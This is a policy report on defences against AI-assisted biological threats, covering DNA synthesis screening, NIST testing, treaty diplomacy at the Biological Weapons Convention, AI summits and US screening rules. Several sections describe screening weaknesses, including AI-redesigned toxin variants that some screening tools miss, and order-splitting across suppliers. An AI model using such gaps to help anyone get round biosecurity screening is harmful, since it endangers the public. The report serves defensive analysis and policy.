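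In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer, as Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins centre recounts (Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members supply most of the world market, promoted a shared protocol for checking orders and customers. A typical check has four steps:

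1. Software compares the order with known sequences of concern. It can compare both the DNA and the protein that the DNA encodes.
2. The company checks who the customer is, whether their institution is genuine and whether their stated purpose makes sense.
3. If the software flags the order, a specialist reviews it and may ask the customer for more information.
4. The company fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

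The second step matters because a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist might order the same sequence. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the risk depends on who is ordering and why, as well as on the order itself.

NIST, the US standards agency, tried out the process as a customer. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports that the agency placed 12 orders for DNA containing fragments of viral genomes, which it uses to help laboratories check their diagnostic tests. For nine of the orders, the company followed up with NIST before supplying anything. The other three were filled without any follow-up, but these were not necessarily failures. NIST gives three possible reasons: the company did not screen, its software classified the sequence as safe, or it spotted the sequence and recognised NIST as a legitimate buyer. The exercise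 is good evidence that many companies notice such orders. Because NIST is a legitimate buyer, the exercise can't show whether they would refuse a customer who shouldn't have the DNA.

### Why designed sequences are harder to recognise

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Quite different chains can fold into similar shapes. An AI tool can therefore redesign a toxin's sequence so that it no longer resembles the original, yet the toxin might still work. Screening software that looks for similar sequences may then miss it.

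Possible protein designs vastly outnumber natural proteins. Lattice Automation and NTI's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025) puts the number of distinct natural proteins at around 10¹², while a chain of 200 amino acids could have 20²⁰⁰ different sequences, or about 10²⁶⁰. Almost all of these would be useless. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fewer than one sequence in 10¹¹ may perform even a simple task such as binding to another molecule. This makes an attacker's job harder too, but AI design tools are useful because they search for the rare sequences that work.

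DNA synthesis companies have no agreed way to handle an order for a sequence that resembles nothing in nature. NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture* describes a "patchwork of case-by-case decisions". A company can pay for a slow follow-up with the customer or fill the order without knowing what it is for.

### The Microsoft and IBBIS study

In October 2025, *Science* published the main test of this weakness, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from Microsoft, IBBIS and companies that make or use screening software used freely available AI tools to generate variants of dangerous proteins, then ran the sequences through screening tools to see whether they would be missed. They did the work on computers and used other software to estimate which variants would probably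 keep their function.

The screening tools missed thousands of variants, although some caught more than others. After the developers patched their software, the tools detected 72% of the variants on average, and 97% of those most likely to keep their function, according to NTI.

The 97% figure is more relevant because a variant that does nothing is no threat. But it is a mean across the tools, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, so a company with a below-average tool has less protection than the figure suggests.

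It also depends on how well software can predict function. NIST later worked with Microsoft and Twist Bioscience to make AI-generated variants of safe proteins in a laboratory. Their predicted structures were similar to the originals', but the variants did not necessarily work. This is mostly reassuring, since many of the variants that got past screening would probably have failed too. But if the predictions are unreliable, a few variants in the "less likely" group, where detection was lower, might work.

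The study therefore doesn't show that anyone can make a working toxin this way. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that producing enough functional toxin from a sequence takes expertise, equipment, time and money. He still thought the risk was serious enough to act on before AI made those later steps easier. The researchers also tested only redesigned versions of existing proteins, so their result doesn't apply to proteins that AI designs from scratch.

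### Testing the screeners

Buyers and regulators need a way to tell whether a company's screening works. Beal, Carter and colleagues (2022) found in *Workshop Report* that there were no shared materials or methods for testing screening software.

NIST has since filled much of this gap. It first built a set of test sequences and sent them, without the answers, to the developers of six tools. Each tool flagged more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all the sequences correctly, as Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) report in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. When a tool's classification differed from NIST's, it was often because the tool's developer defined a sequence of concern differently.

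Since August 2025, DNA companies have been able to take a new test every month. They get 1,000 sequences through IBBIS or one of two other organisations, mark each one "flag" or "no flag" and send back their answers. Of the 1,000 sequences, 200 are sequences of concern, 200 are harmless and 600 do not count towards the score. NIST receives the results without the companies' names.

To pass, a company must flag more than 95% of the sequences of concern (its sensitivity) and correctly classify more than 75% of the graded sequences (its accuracy). As of July 2026, the median sensitivity was 96.75% and the median accuracy was 97.88%.

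These are good scores, but the monthly test measures baseline screening, not performance against AI redesigns. Companies also know when they are taking it. ARI, a US advocacy group, argues in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that the previous US system, which let companies vouch for their own compliance, left dangerous gaps. It wants outside auditors to try to get suspicious sequences and customers past a company's checks. Hopkins similarly recommends enforceable rules based on NIST's tests and international standards.

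Publishing each company's results would put pressure on those with weak screening, but it would also show attackers which companies to order from. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) calls for policies that leave attackers unsure which companies might let an order through. It would be sensible to give regulators the results with company names and the public only the totals, which is one step beyond what NIST does now.

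### A worked example with 100,000 orders

Software that flags more orders misses fewer threats but raises more false alarms. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, each for one sequence, and 100 are for sequences of concern. Most of those 100 would come from legitimate researchers, but the company needs to look at all of them.

NIST's test has equal numbers of dangerous and harmless graded sequences, so accuracy is the average of the scores on the two groups. A company with the median accuracy (0.9788) and the median score on dangerous sequences (0.9675) would correctly clear 2 × 0.9788 − 0.9675 = 0.9901 of harmless sequences, a false-alarm rate of 0.99%. The table compares this company with one using an invented, stricter setting and one that barely passes NIST's test.

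| Company | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Sequences of concern flagged | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's median scores | 96.75% | 0.99% | 97 | 3 | 989 | 9% |
| Stricter setting | 99% | 5% | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Just passing NIST's test | 95% | 45% | 95 | 5 | 44,955 | 0.2% |

Even at the median company, about 10 of 11 flags are false alarms, because harmless orders are far more common. If a specialist spends half an hour on each flag, the median company needs about 540 hours of review a year and the stricter one about 2,550. The stricter company spends roughly 2,000 extra hours to catch two more orders.

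This might be worth the money if one of those orders could contribute to a pandemic, but the company bears the cost of a benefit that goes to everyone. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* explains that companies that screen are at a commercial disadvantage because they have to employ specialists to assess flags, and that the burden grows as DNA gets cheaper. A company left to choose for itself will probably screen less strictly than the public would want.

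The last row also shows that NIST's accuracy requirement is too loose to identify software a company could use, because a tool could pass while wrongly flagging nearly half of all harmless sequences. Real orders may be easier to clear than the test sequences, so false-alarm rates may be lower in practice, but a separate limit on false alarms would still make the test more useful.

If ten of the 100 sequences were AI redesigns and the software caught 72% of them, it would miss about three, as many as it missed among the other 90. If it caught 97%, it would probably miss none.

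### Free screening software

The convenors' oldest proposal is to give every company the same basic screening software. A working group organised by NTI and the World Economic Forum proposed this software, called the Common Mechanism, in 2020, and experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America guided its design over the next three years. IBBIS now offers it for free.

*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes software that screens orders in three stages. The software first compares an order with models that recognise known toxins, genes that help pathogens cause disease, and many variants of each sequence. It then searches public databases for the organism that the order most closely resembles and checks whether that organism is on an official control list. If the organism is a controlled virus, the software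 flags the order. Finally, if it is another kind of controlled organism, such as a bacterium, the software checks whether the gene has a routine function in many harmless species, and clears the order if it does.

Some genes from dangerous bacteria are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless, and the software leaves those to the company's judgment.

The Common Mechanism is designed to address companies' practical objections about cost and secrecy. A company pays only for computing. Customers' sequences can be valuable, and companies often promise in their contracts not to share them, so a company can run the Common Mechanism on its own computers without sending anything outside.

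Wheeler and colleagues also chose to flag only sequences from pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate. This makes it easier for countries to agree on the software and keeps false alarms down. But they acknowledge that it covers only a fraction of the sequences someone could misuse. Companies can add their own databases, and some already screen more widely.

Publishing the code lets attackers study it. Wheeler and colleagues reply that outside experts can study it too and report weaknesses, as they do in cybersecurity. They also expect the software to improve security overall because companies that would otherwise not screen orders will use it. These arguments are persuasive for a basic tool built from public data. They would be less persuasive for a database of newly designed variants, and Wheeler and colleagues suggest limiting such databases to approved users.

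### Predicting what a sequence does

Updating screening software to recognise more variants may not work indefinitely, because design tools will keep improving. Abel and colleagues, who include staff of IBBIS, Johns Hopkins, Microsoft, NIST and Twist Bioscience, therefore want software to predict what a protein would do, regardless of what it looks like.

Nobody can yet do this reliably for every protein, but they argue that a screener doesn't need to. It can instead check whether it can confidently rule out one particular harmful function. A small model could learn to do this for a single type of toxin, and a person would review any order for which the model couldn't rule that function out.

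They suggest starting with toxins because scientists understand them well and governments already control many of them. The proteins that viruses use to enter cells would come next. Functions that depend on complicated interactions with the body, such as suppressing the immune system, would have to come later.

False alarms are a problem here too. Suppose the company in the example ran 20 of these models on every order, and each wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless orders independently of the others. Together they would flag about 9.5% of harmless orders, or roughly 9,500 a year. Abel and colleagues recognise that using many separate models may scale badly, and suggest combining several kinds of prediction into one judgment.

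The training data is also sensitive, since a list of changes that keep a toxin working could help an attacker. Under the proposal, secure institutions would train the models and only trusted companies would receive them. Other companies would send their orders to a screening service, which would again risk exposing customers' secrets.

Better laboratory data would help show when the predictions fail. NIST and its partners have measured the activity of more than 30,000 enzyme variants from seven AI models, and in a later project they tested about 40,000 more in just over two months. Tests at that speed could keep up reasonably well with new design tools. But in July 2026, some of the *Science* researchers wrote that no screening system that predicts function was ready for companies to use.

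### A signed record of the design

For unfamiliar sequences, NTI wants DNA companies to be able to consult the signed design record that it has prototyped with Lattice Automation. The system works as follows:

1. While a scientist works on a design, the design tool records each change, who made it, when, and with which program.
2. When the scientist exports the design, the tool calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds it to the record.
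3. The tool signs the record with a secret digital key.
4. The DNA company uses a matching public key to confirm that nobody has altered the record. It then recalculates the checksum to make sure that the record belongs to this design.
5. If both checks succeed, a reviewer can go back through earlier versions of the design and see how it developed.

For example, a reviewer who sees an unfamiliar protein might find that the scientist spent two months making a common industrial enzyme more stable. That would be a good reason to clear the order without a long exchange of emails.

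The record is sent separately from the design, so companies can keep their existing ordering systems. It can also describe a change without revealing the sequence, which protects trade secrets.

Lattice Automation and NTI acknowledge the proposal's technical problems. Two design tools might save the same sequence in slightly different formats, which would produce different checksums and cause the company to reject a genuine record. Developers would need to agree on one format and on how to share keys. The proposal also assumes that nobody has tampered with the design software.

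The bigger weakness is that an attacker can send no record. At first, the system would therefore mostly help honest customers prove their honesty, leaving reviewers more time for everyone else. If nearly every design tool adopted it, reviewers would have reason to question an order that lacked a record. But a small laboratory with old software might then face more questions than a rich one, as with managed access. Some scientists may also dislike a system that NTI describes as creating a "digital fingerprint" of who did what.

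### Benchtop synthesizers

With a benchtop synthesizer, the machine or its manufacturer has to do the screening. Most manufacturers expect the machine to send each sequence to them, or to an online service, before making it. The alternative is to build the screening software into the machine. Wheeler and colleagues describe a machine that refuses any flagged sequence unless the user has a digital key that authorises it. A user without a key would have to order the DNA from a company.

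Online screening is easier to update and lets a person review flags. Built-in screening keeps the user's work private, but its results must be clear because nobody is there to review them. It is therefore better suited to a short list of well-established threats, such as the one in the Common Mechanism.

Neither approach deals with machines already in laboratories. The US policy of November 2026, which will require federally funded researchers to buy from approved suppliers, covers only new machines. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but doesn't oblige them to. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers this a continuing risk. Most older machines make only short pieces of DNA, which limits the danger for now.

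### What critics say screening will miss

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the US policy but worries about short fragments. The policy requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the paired chemical letters of DNA), and an attacker might split an order among several suppliers.

The *Science* researchers partly answered this in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), where they tested the patched tools on pieces of the AI-redesigned sequences. Two of the four tools worked well on pieces as short as 50 letters without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. But the researchers concluded that very short pieces may contain too little information for any software to assess alone. A company may need to look at the customer and their other orders.

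That works only if the orders go to the same company. Companies would need a way to compare suspicious orders with one another without breaking their confidentiality promises, and none of these proposals fully provides one.

A second criticism is that an attacker can avoid companies that screen. Free software makes it cheaper for other companies to start screening, but they would still have to pay people to review flagged orders. The convenors therefore want governments to make screening compulsory. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* asks Congress to extend the US requirements beyond federally funded science. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to support such rules, because their competitors would have to pay the same costs. Hopkins is right to warn that industry could gain too much influence over the rules, though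 companies' commercial interest in them doesn't make them a bad idea.

Companies also need to agree on what to screen for. Otherwise, when one company refuses an order, the customer can try another with a different list. IBBIS leads a consortium on common standards, according to *Closing the implementation gap*.

Gronvall's broader objection is that people can modify DNA in many ways without ordering it, so a policy focused on synthesis leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen. She supports screening as one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whatever the source of an outbreak.

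Her objection is strongest for natural pathogens, which someone could obtain from a sample or by altering a related organism. It is weaker for AI designs, because someone who wants a sequence that has never existed in nature will usually need synthetic DNA from a supplier or a benchtop machine. Screening could therefore be especially useful against AI-designed threats if the software can recognise them.

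## Taking recommendations to AI summits and Biological Weapons Convention meetings

Convenors can write screening software and draft tests for AI models, but only governments can require others to use them. Since 2023, nonprofits have had two main places to argue to diplomats for requiring their use. At AI summits, leaders and ministers meet AI companies, and the host country has a lot of influence over the agenda. At meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, officials from the treaty's 190 member states make decisions by consensus.

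### How a nonprofit reaches diplomats

Only states negotiate at BWC meetings. Nonprofits and research institutes attend under rule 44(5) of the rules of procedure, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). They can reach delegates there in several ways.

| Route | What it takes | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Permission to attend | Access to open sessions and to delegates in the corridors |
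| Side event | A room, speakers and often a free lunch | About 90 minutes with whichever delegates turn up |
| Help from a state | A government willing to co-host an event or submit a working paper | With a working paper, an official document and perhaps wording in the draft |
| Private briefing | A delegate's time and trust | A chance to explain a subject or suggest wording, though outsiders rarely learn the result |

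A working paper is the most valuable of these, because the group that drafts the treaty's reforms uses papers from states. Private briefings matter more than they seem to. Before the BWC's 2022 review conference, several organisations taught diplomats how governments use scientific advice. By February 2026, perhaps only a handful of the delegates in the room had received that training, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), because the other diplomats who received it had moved to new posts. A nonprofit that briefs a delegation on AI should expect to repeat the briefing in three years.

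Under the October 2025 draft, a foundation or nonprofit that gave at least 20% of the target for a new cooperation fund could also have observed the fund's steering group and spoken at its meetings. In February 2026, delegates disagreed over whether this would give donors too much influence, and Russia objected to letting observers address meetings at all.

Two lunchtime events in August 2025 show how much a side event depends on the official text. The Biological Security Research Centre at London Metropolitan University held one of them, on teaching biosecurity, at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 12 August. Its announcement, *Biosecurity education* (2025), linked the event to an education network that the chair had already included in his draft. The October version of the draft still recommended a network of that kind.

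The next day, NTI held one of its two side events during the session, as NTI (2025) announced. NTI presented the AIxBio Global Forum's July statement and asked what states, companies and civil society could do about AI and biology. But the event as advertised was not linked to any paragraph under negotiation. In October, the draft's recommendations on science referred to "emerging and converging technologies" without naming AI.

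This doesn't show that the first event succeeded and the second failed, since the education network was already in the text. But delegates who liked the first event could return to the meeting and defend a paragraph, while those who liked NTI's could only agree that the subject was important.

### The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The official texts of the first two summits both mentioned biological risks. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China said they were especially concerned about AI risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers were more specific, warning of models that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. This is close to the kind of capability threshold that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and others were asking for,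 but the ministers did not say what a government should do when a model reaches it.

By the Paris summit of February 2025, attention had shifted away from risks. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown University researcher who attended, told The Cipher Brief that they "were sort of pushed off to the side". The summit's final statement listed priorities such as wider access to AI, jobs and sustainability, but not biological weapons.

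The two best-documented biosecurity events of any summit took place in Paris on 11 February. One was a two-hour session on priorities for safety and security in the life sciences, hosted by the École normale supérieure, where Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security spoke. The session was full, according to ENS-PSL's *Tom Inglesby* page, which is some evidence of interest but doesn't show who attended.

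The other event, held by NTI and RAND, had official status and about 25 participants. They included staff of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. NTI wanted the group to work on red lines for AI capabilities, a research agenda for safeguards, and ways for the institutes to share resources. Participants also discussed expanding the institutes' international network, which governments had called for at Seoul.

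Institutes were a sensible audience because they can start testing for a dangerous capability before leaders agree on a statement about it. The event could therefore be useful even if the summit's statement didn't mention biology. Its weakness was that the participants came from "advanced industrial economies", as Attal-Juncqua and colleagues put it, which left out most of the countries in the BWC. RAND also published its account more than seven months later, too late to help anyone who wanted to follow up soon after the summit.

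During a conference in Munich that same month, CEPI, NTI and Brown University's Pandemic Center brought senior health officials together with younger biosecurity specialists from the Global South. The younger group later issued a declaration and an opinion article, according to CEPI's *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness*. Having participants write their own text is a good way to keep hosts from speaking for them.

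After Paris, NTI promised to keep pressing for safety at future summits. The hosts of the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026, named it the AI Impact Summit, whereas the first, at Bletchley, had been the AI Safety Summit. Butchello's case for making funders pay for safeguards suited an Indian audience better than another warning about catastrophe would have.

### Why the treaty moves slowly

In 2022 the BWC's members set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it missed that date. Its last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider its report in 2027.

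The group works by consensus, so any member can veto a text. The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, has described the outcome of consensus as a solution that nobody likes but everyone can live with. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from inside the negotiations, identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. In August 2026, the United States was the only delegation to hold out against new wording on the geographical and gender balance of scientific advisers.

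Agreement on a single paragraph is also provisional. Delegates accept each paragraph on the assumption that the whole report will pass, and if it doesn't, no state is bound by what it accepted. On the first day of the August session, some delegations would not formally accept wording they had already agreed to in informal talks, and Meyer ended the day's meeting early.

States had agreed, at least informally, on about 60% of the text at the start of February 2026, 75% by the end of that week and 93.5% by late August. These percentages are based on word count, so they don't reflect how difficult the remaining text is, and it includes some of the oldest disputes. Countries that export biotechnology want to decide for themselves what to sell, while importers want to be able to challenge refusals. States also disagree about whether the annual meeting of members should be able to take decisions,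 or only the review conference, which meets every five years.

A reasonable argument for consensus is that a ban on biological weapons is mainly about what governments do in secret, and a rule that Russia, Iran or the United States had voted against would probably not change what those governments do. Some delegations also see consensus as the foundation of diplomacy between states. But reaching consensus takes time, which is a particular problem with AI. One specialist has told delegates that AI developers update their models in weeks, while diplomatic cycles take years.

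If the talks fail, much of the work on science could fail too. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. It bans the use of biological weapons, so it would be better suited to investigating an attack than to preventing one.

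### AI in the treaty's drafts

The most important part of the draft for convenors is a proposed science mechanism. Under the October 2025 version, every member state could send an expert to a large review group. A committee of 25 would then write an annual report with findings and recommendations. Temporary working groups of up to 15 people could study one subject in depth, and their chairs could invite specialists from universities, companies and other organisations. An expert from NTI's Forum or RAND could therefore advise the treaty's working groups directly.

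A review conference would choose the mechanism's broad themes, and the annual meeting could then assign specific topics within them, so the mechanism would not automatically cover AI. *Panelists’ Recommendations* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, includes changes proposed by three specialists. One of them, Cassidy Nelson, wanted states to name AI and the life sciences as the first theme straight away. Otherwise, she argued, they could set up the mechanism and then spend another year deciding what to study.

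The three panellists tied much of their advice to particular parts of the draft, which most forum statements don't do. A sympathetic delegate could therefore copy the advice into a speech or a working paper.

| Panellist | Proposal | Where it would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson | Make AI and the life sciences the first theme | The science mechanism |
| Nelson | Use AI to look for simulated violations in public information and trade data | Practice runs of verification |
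| Nelson | Count cloud computing and secure access to AI models as assistance to other countries | The cooperation mechanism |
| Nelson | Extend voluntary codes of conduct to people who work in AI and computational biology | The section on science |
| Geoffrey Otim | Agree on common safety filters, levels of access and audits for biological AI tools, with help for the Global South | A new framework |
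| Sana Zakaria | Share the mechanism's findings on biological AI tools quickly, so that countries can find gaps in their own rules | The science and cooperation mechanisms |

Some of these proposals would run into existing disputes. Nelson's proposal on codes of conduct builds on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which the draft welcomed in October 2025. In August 2026, the United States proposed deleting the sentence about them. Iran wanted states only to "take note" of the guidelines, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Delegates who can't agree on how to refer to guidelines written for laboratory scientists may be reluctant to extend them to software engineers.

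Her idea about computing power is more promising. Many countries lack the chips to run large biological models, and API access would let their scientists use a model while its developer kept the weights. This could benefit importers without requiring exporters to hand over the technology. But an exporter could still refuse access, so the proposal would not end the argument over who decides.

Otim's framework is the closest to what the forums recommend, but it is probably the hardest to achieve, because 190 states would have to agree on what makes an AI tool dangerous. Even specialists find it difficult to agree on this.

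AI has featured less in states' own papers. When the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper before it was from Iran, on attacks against medical and biological facilities. Still, Meyer discussed the viruses that researchers had designed with AI in his opening remarks. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and states' ability to understand and govern them, and told delegates that closing it was "precisely why our work here matters". His remarks as chair weren't binding, but nonprofits could quote them to delegates who thought AI should be discussed at other meetings.

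On the last two days of that session, UNIDIR and the treaty's small support office held two events on science. UNIDIR, as a UN institute, is a more neutral host than an American nonprofit. According to UNIDIR (2026), RAND presented its observatory for rating the risks of biological AI tools, and IBBIS presented its DNA screening software and a map of DNA suppliers. Governments could use these tools in their own countries even if the negotiations failed.

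The timing was poor, though. Negotiators spent most of those two days in small closed groups, and some countries had only one person available, who had to choose between hearing about AI and protecting their country's position on the text.

### The US proposal to verify the treaty with AI

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001 and had hesitated to discuss the subject since then. Russia called the idea "brilliant". *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a review by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reports that US officials encouraged other countries to join the initiative at a UN committee that autumn.

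Verification is hard because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector learns little from finding a fermenter. AI might help by comparing large amounts of information, such as publications, purchases and shipping records, and flagging inconsistencies for people to check. Researchers in Hamburg are also testing a model that learns the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in a factory and raises an alarm if the strain may have been replaced with a harmful one. UNIDIR describes that work as early-stage. Neither use would prove a violation, and an accused state would want reasons to trust the software.

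Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, argued that diplomats should worry less about the technical details and use the political attention. They could suggest that the United States export AI tools to help poorer countries with medical research and with the voluntary reports that members of the Biological Weapons Convention submit each year. But he noted that the speech had led to nothing further by early December.

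The Working Group met a few days later. The United States did not submit a working paper, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) recounts. Instead, it held a lunchtime side event on 15 December, with an under secretary of state and officials from three other departments. The under secretary, Thomas DiNanno, suggested several uses for AI:

- helping states prepare their annual reports
- flagging research that might be a problem
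- monitoring supply chains and detecting attacks early
- improving the screening of DNA orders.

He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not mention AI in his last paragraph, which discussed verification. An attendee from a nonprofit asked how anyone would establish that AI verification works and keep people's confidence in it, but the officials avoided the question.

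The Trench, whose author has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, concluded that Trump never had a specific system in mind. The evidence supports that view. A government with a real plan would probably have put it in a working paper, since it could not persuade 189 other states to accept it without one. In August 2026, the United States was still questioning whether verification measures should be legally binding.

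Even so, Fluegel's advice was reasonable. DiNanno's list included two things that nonprofits already wanted, help with reporting and better DNA screening. NTI was among the first organisations to respond to the speech with ideas for how AI might help. It can now quote a senior US official in support of screening, which is useful, although much less so than a verification system would be.

The episode also shows the limits of side events. The United States had four departments on the platform at a lunch event and still could not produce a negotiating position from it, so a nonprofit should not expect to do better.

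### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would avoid the consensus problem. On 24 September 2026, the day Presidents Trump and Xi met, NTI published an essay by Nathan Paxton urging them to begin addressing AI and biological weapons. Paxton was more concerned with what each government believes about the other than with what AI can do. He argued that if the United States seeks superiority in AI and shuts China out, Chinese leaders may assume the worst about American intentions in biology too. They might then expand their own biological research for defence, which could look to Washington like a weapons programme.

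This argument suits two presidents better than the one about lone attackers, because it concerns a problem that only they can fix. It is also speculative, because Paxton draws on a general theory of how rivals misread each other and doesn't offer evidence that Chinese leaders have changed their view of US biological intentions.

After the September meeting, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to Voice of America, the US treasury secretary said both sides wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI. The main reported commitments from the two meetings concerned AI in general or its military use, not biology specifically. The incident channel could carry a warning that someone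 had used a model to work on a pathogen, but only if both governments count this as an AI incident.

### What connects the two tracks

The clearest written link between the AI summits and the BWC is the *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity*, which a working group within the Global Health Security Agenda issued in June 2024. The statement borrows NTI's wording, lists all six recommendations from NTI's 2023 report, welcomes the Bletchley Declaration and encourages work on AI through the BWC. It also praises the 2023 US executive order and encourages DNA suppliers in other countries to meet the American screening standard.

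Nearly 70 countries belong to the Agenda, but the statement comes from a group of government and nonprofit experts and doesn't commit those countries to anything. It names the BWC twice in the same list, under two different abbreviations, so it probably didn't go through the line-by-line negotiation that a treaty text gets. Its practical value is that a health ministry can cite it when asking the foreign ministry to raise AI in Geneva.

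The other existing links are mostly individual people. Zakaria co-wrote RAND's account of the Paris workshop and later proposed wording for the BWC draft. RAND took part in the Paris summit and then showed its risk ratings to delegates in Geneva. These connections are useful, but they depend on a few specialists keeping their jobs and funding.

A formal link would require one meeting to pass work to the other. AI safety institutes could, for example, send their test results to the BWC's science mechanism, which could explain them to countries that have no institute. The October 2025 draft would allow this, since the mechanism's job would include advising on dangerous new technology and on how governments manage it. But the mechanism does not exist yet. Even if delegates finish the report in December 2026, the 2027 review conference would have to approve it and choose the first theme, and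 any member could object to choosing AI.

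## What governments have adopted

Governments can regulate domestic DNA suppliers and AI developers without waiting for BWC members to agree. The United States has gone furthest on DNA, with a screening policy that takes full effect in October 2027, while the European Union has gone furthest on general-purpose AI models, requiring companies to assess the most powerful ones. Each relies mostly on voluntary action or unfinished legislation for the other subject.

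A measure's effect depends on its legal form as well as its wording. A law binds everyone it covers until the legislature changes it. A US executive order mainly directs federal agencies, which can attach conditions to their grants, and the next president can cancel it. Guidance is not binding. Hopkins counts 18 federal actions on synthesis screening in the four years from 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. But the count includes letters, reports and bills that never passed, so it reflects interest more than regulation.

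### The United States from 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 covered both AI models and synthetic DNA. It required companies training the largest models to give the government the results of any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to acquire. The order set no pass mark and gave no agency the power to stop a release.

On DNA, the order led to OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released on 29 April 2024. Scientists with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers that followed the framework. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two planned stages:

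- From 26 April 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (the single letters of DNA or RNA) against US control lists, and check the customer behind any flagged order.
- From 13 October 2026, they would screen sequences of 50 or more nucleotides. They would also look for harmful sequences from organisms not on the lists, and for short orders that could form a longer sequence of concern.

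The change of president disrupted this timetable. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which put the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, he signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. The order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding.

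OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, researchers had a framework that the government had promised to replace, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 states the administration's intentions but has no legal force. It called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers with robust screening and customer checks, and for the government to enforce this instead of accepting suppliers' assurances. It also proposed a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, which would help when someone splits an order among several companies.

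### The screening policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, and institutions that receive a share of another recipient's grant, will have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers from "Adherent Suppliers". The US health department, working with the agriculture department, will keep a public list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), a guide for research institutions.

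The main change from the 2024 framework is that the government will check whether screening works.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | The same group, including institutions that share a grant |
| Evidence that screening works | Mainly the supplier's own word | NIST sets standards, verifies the screening services and tests them with simulated attacks |
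| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening services report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |

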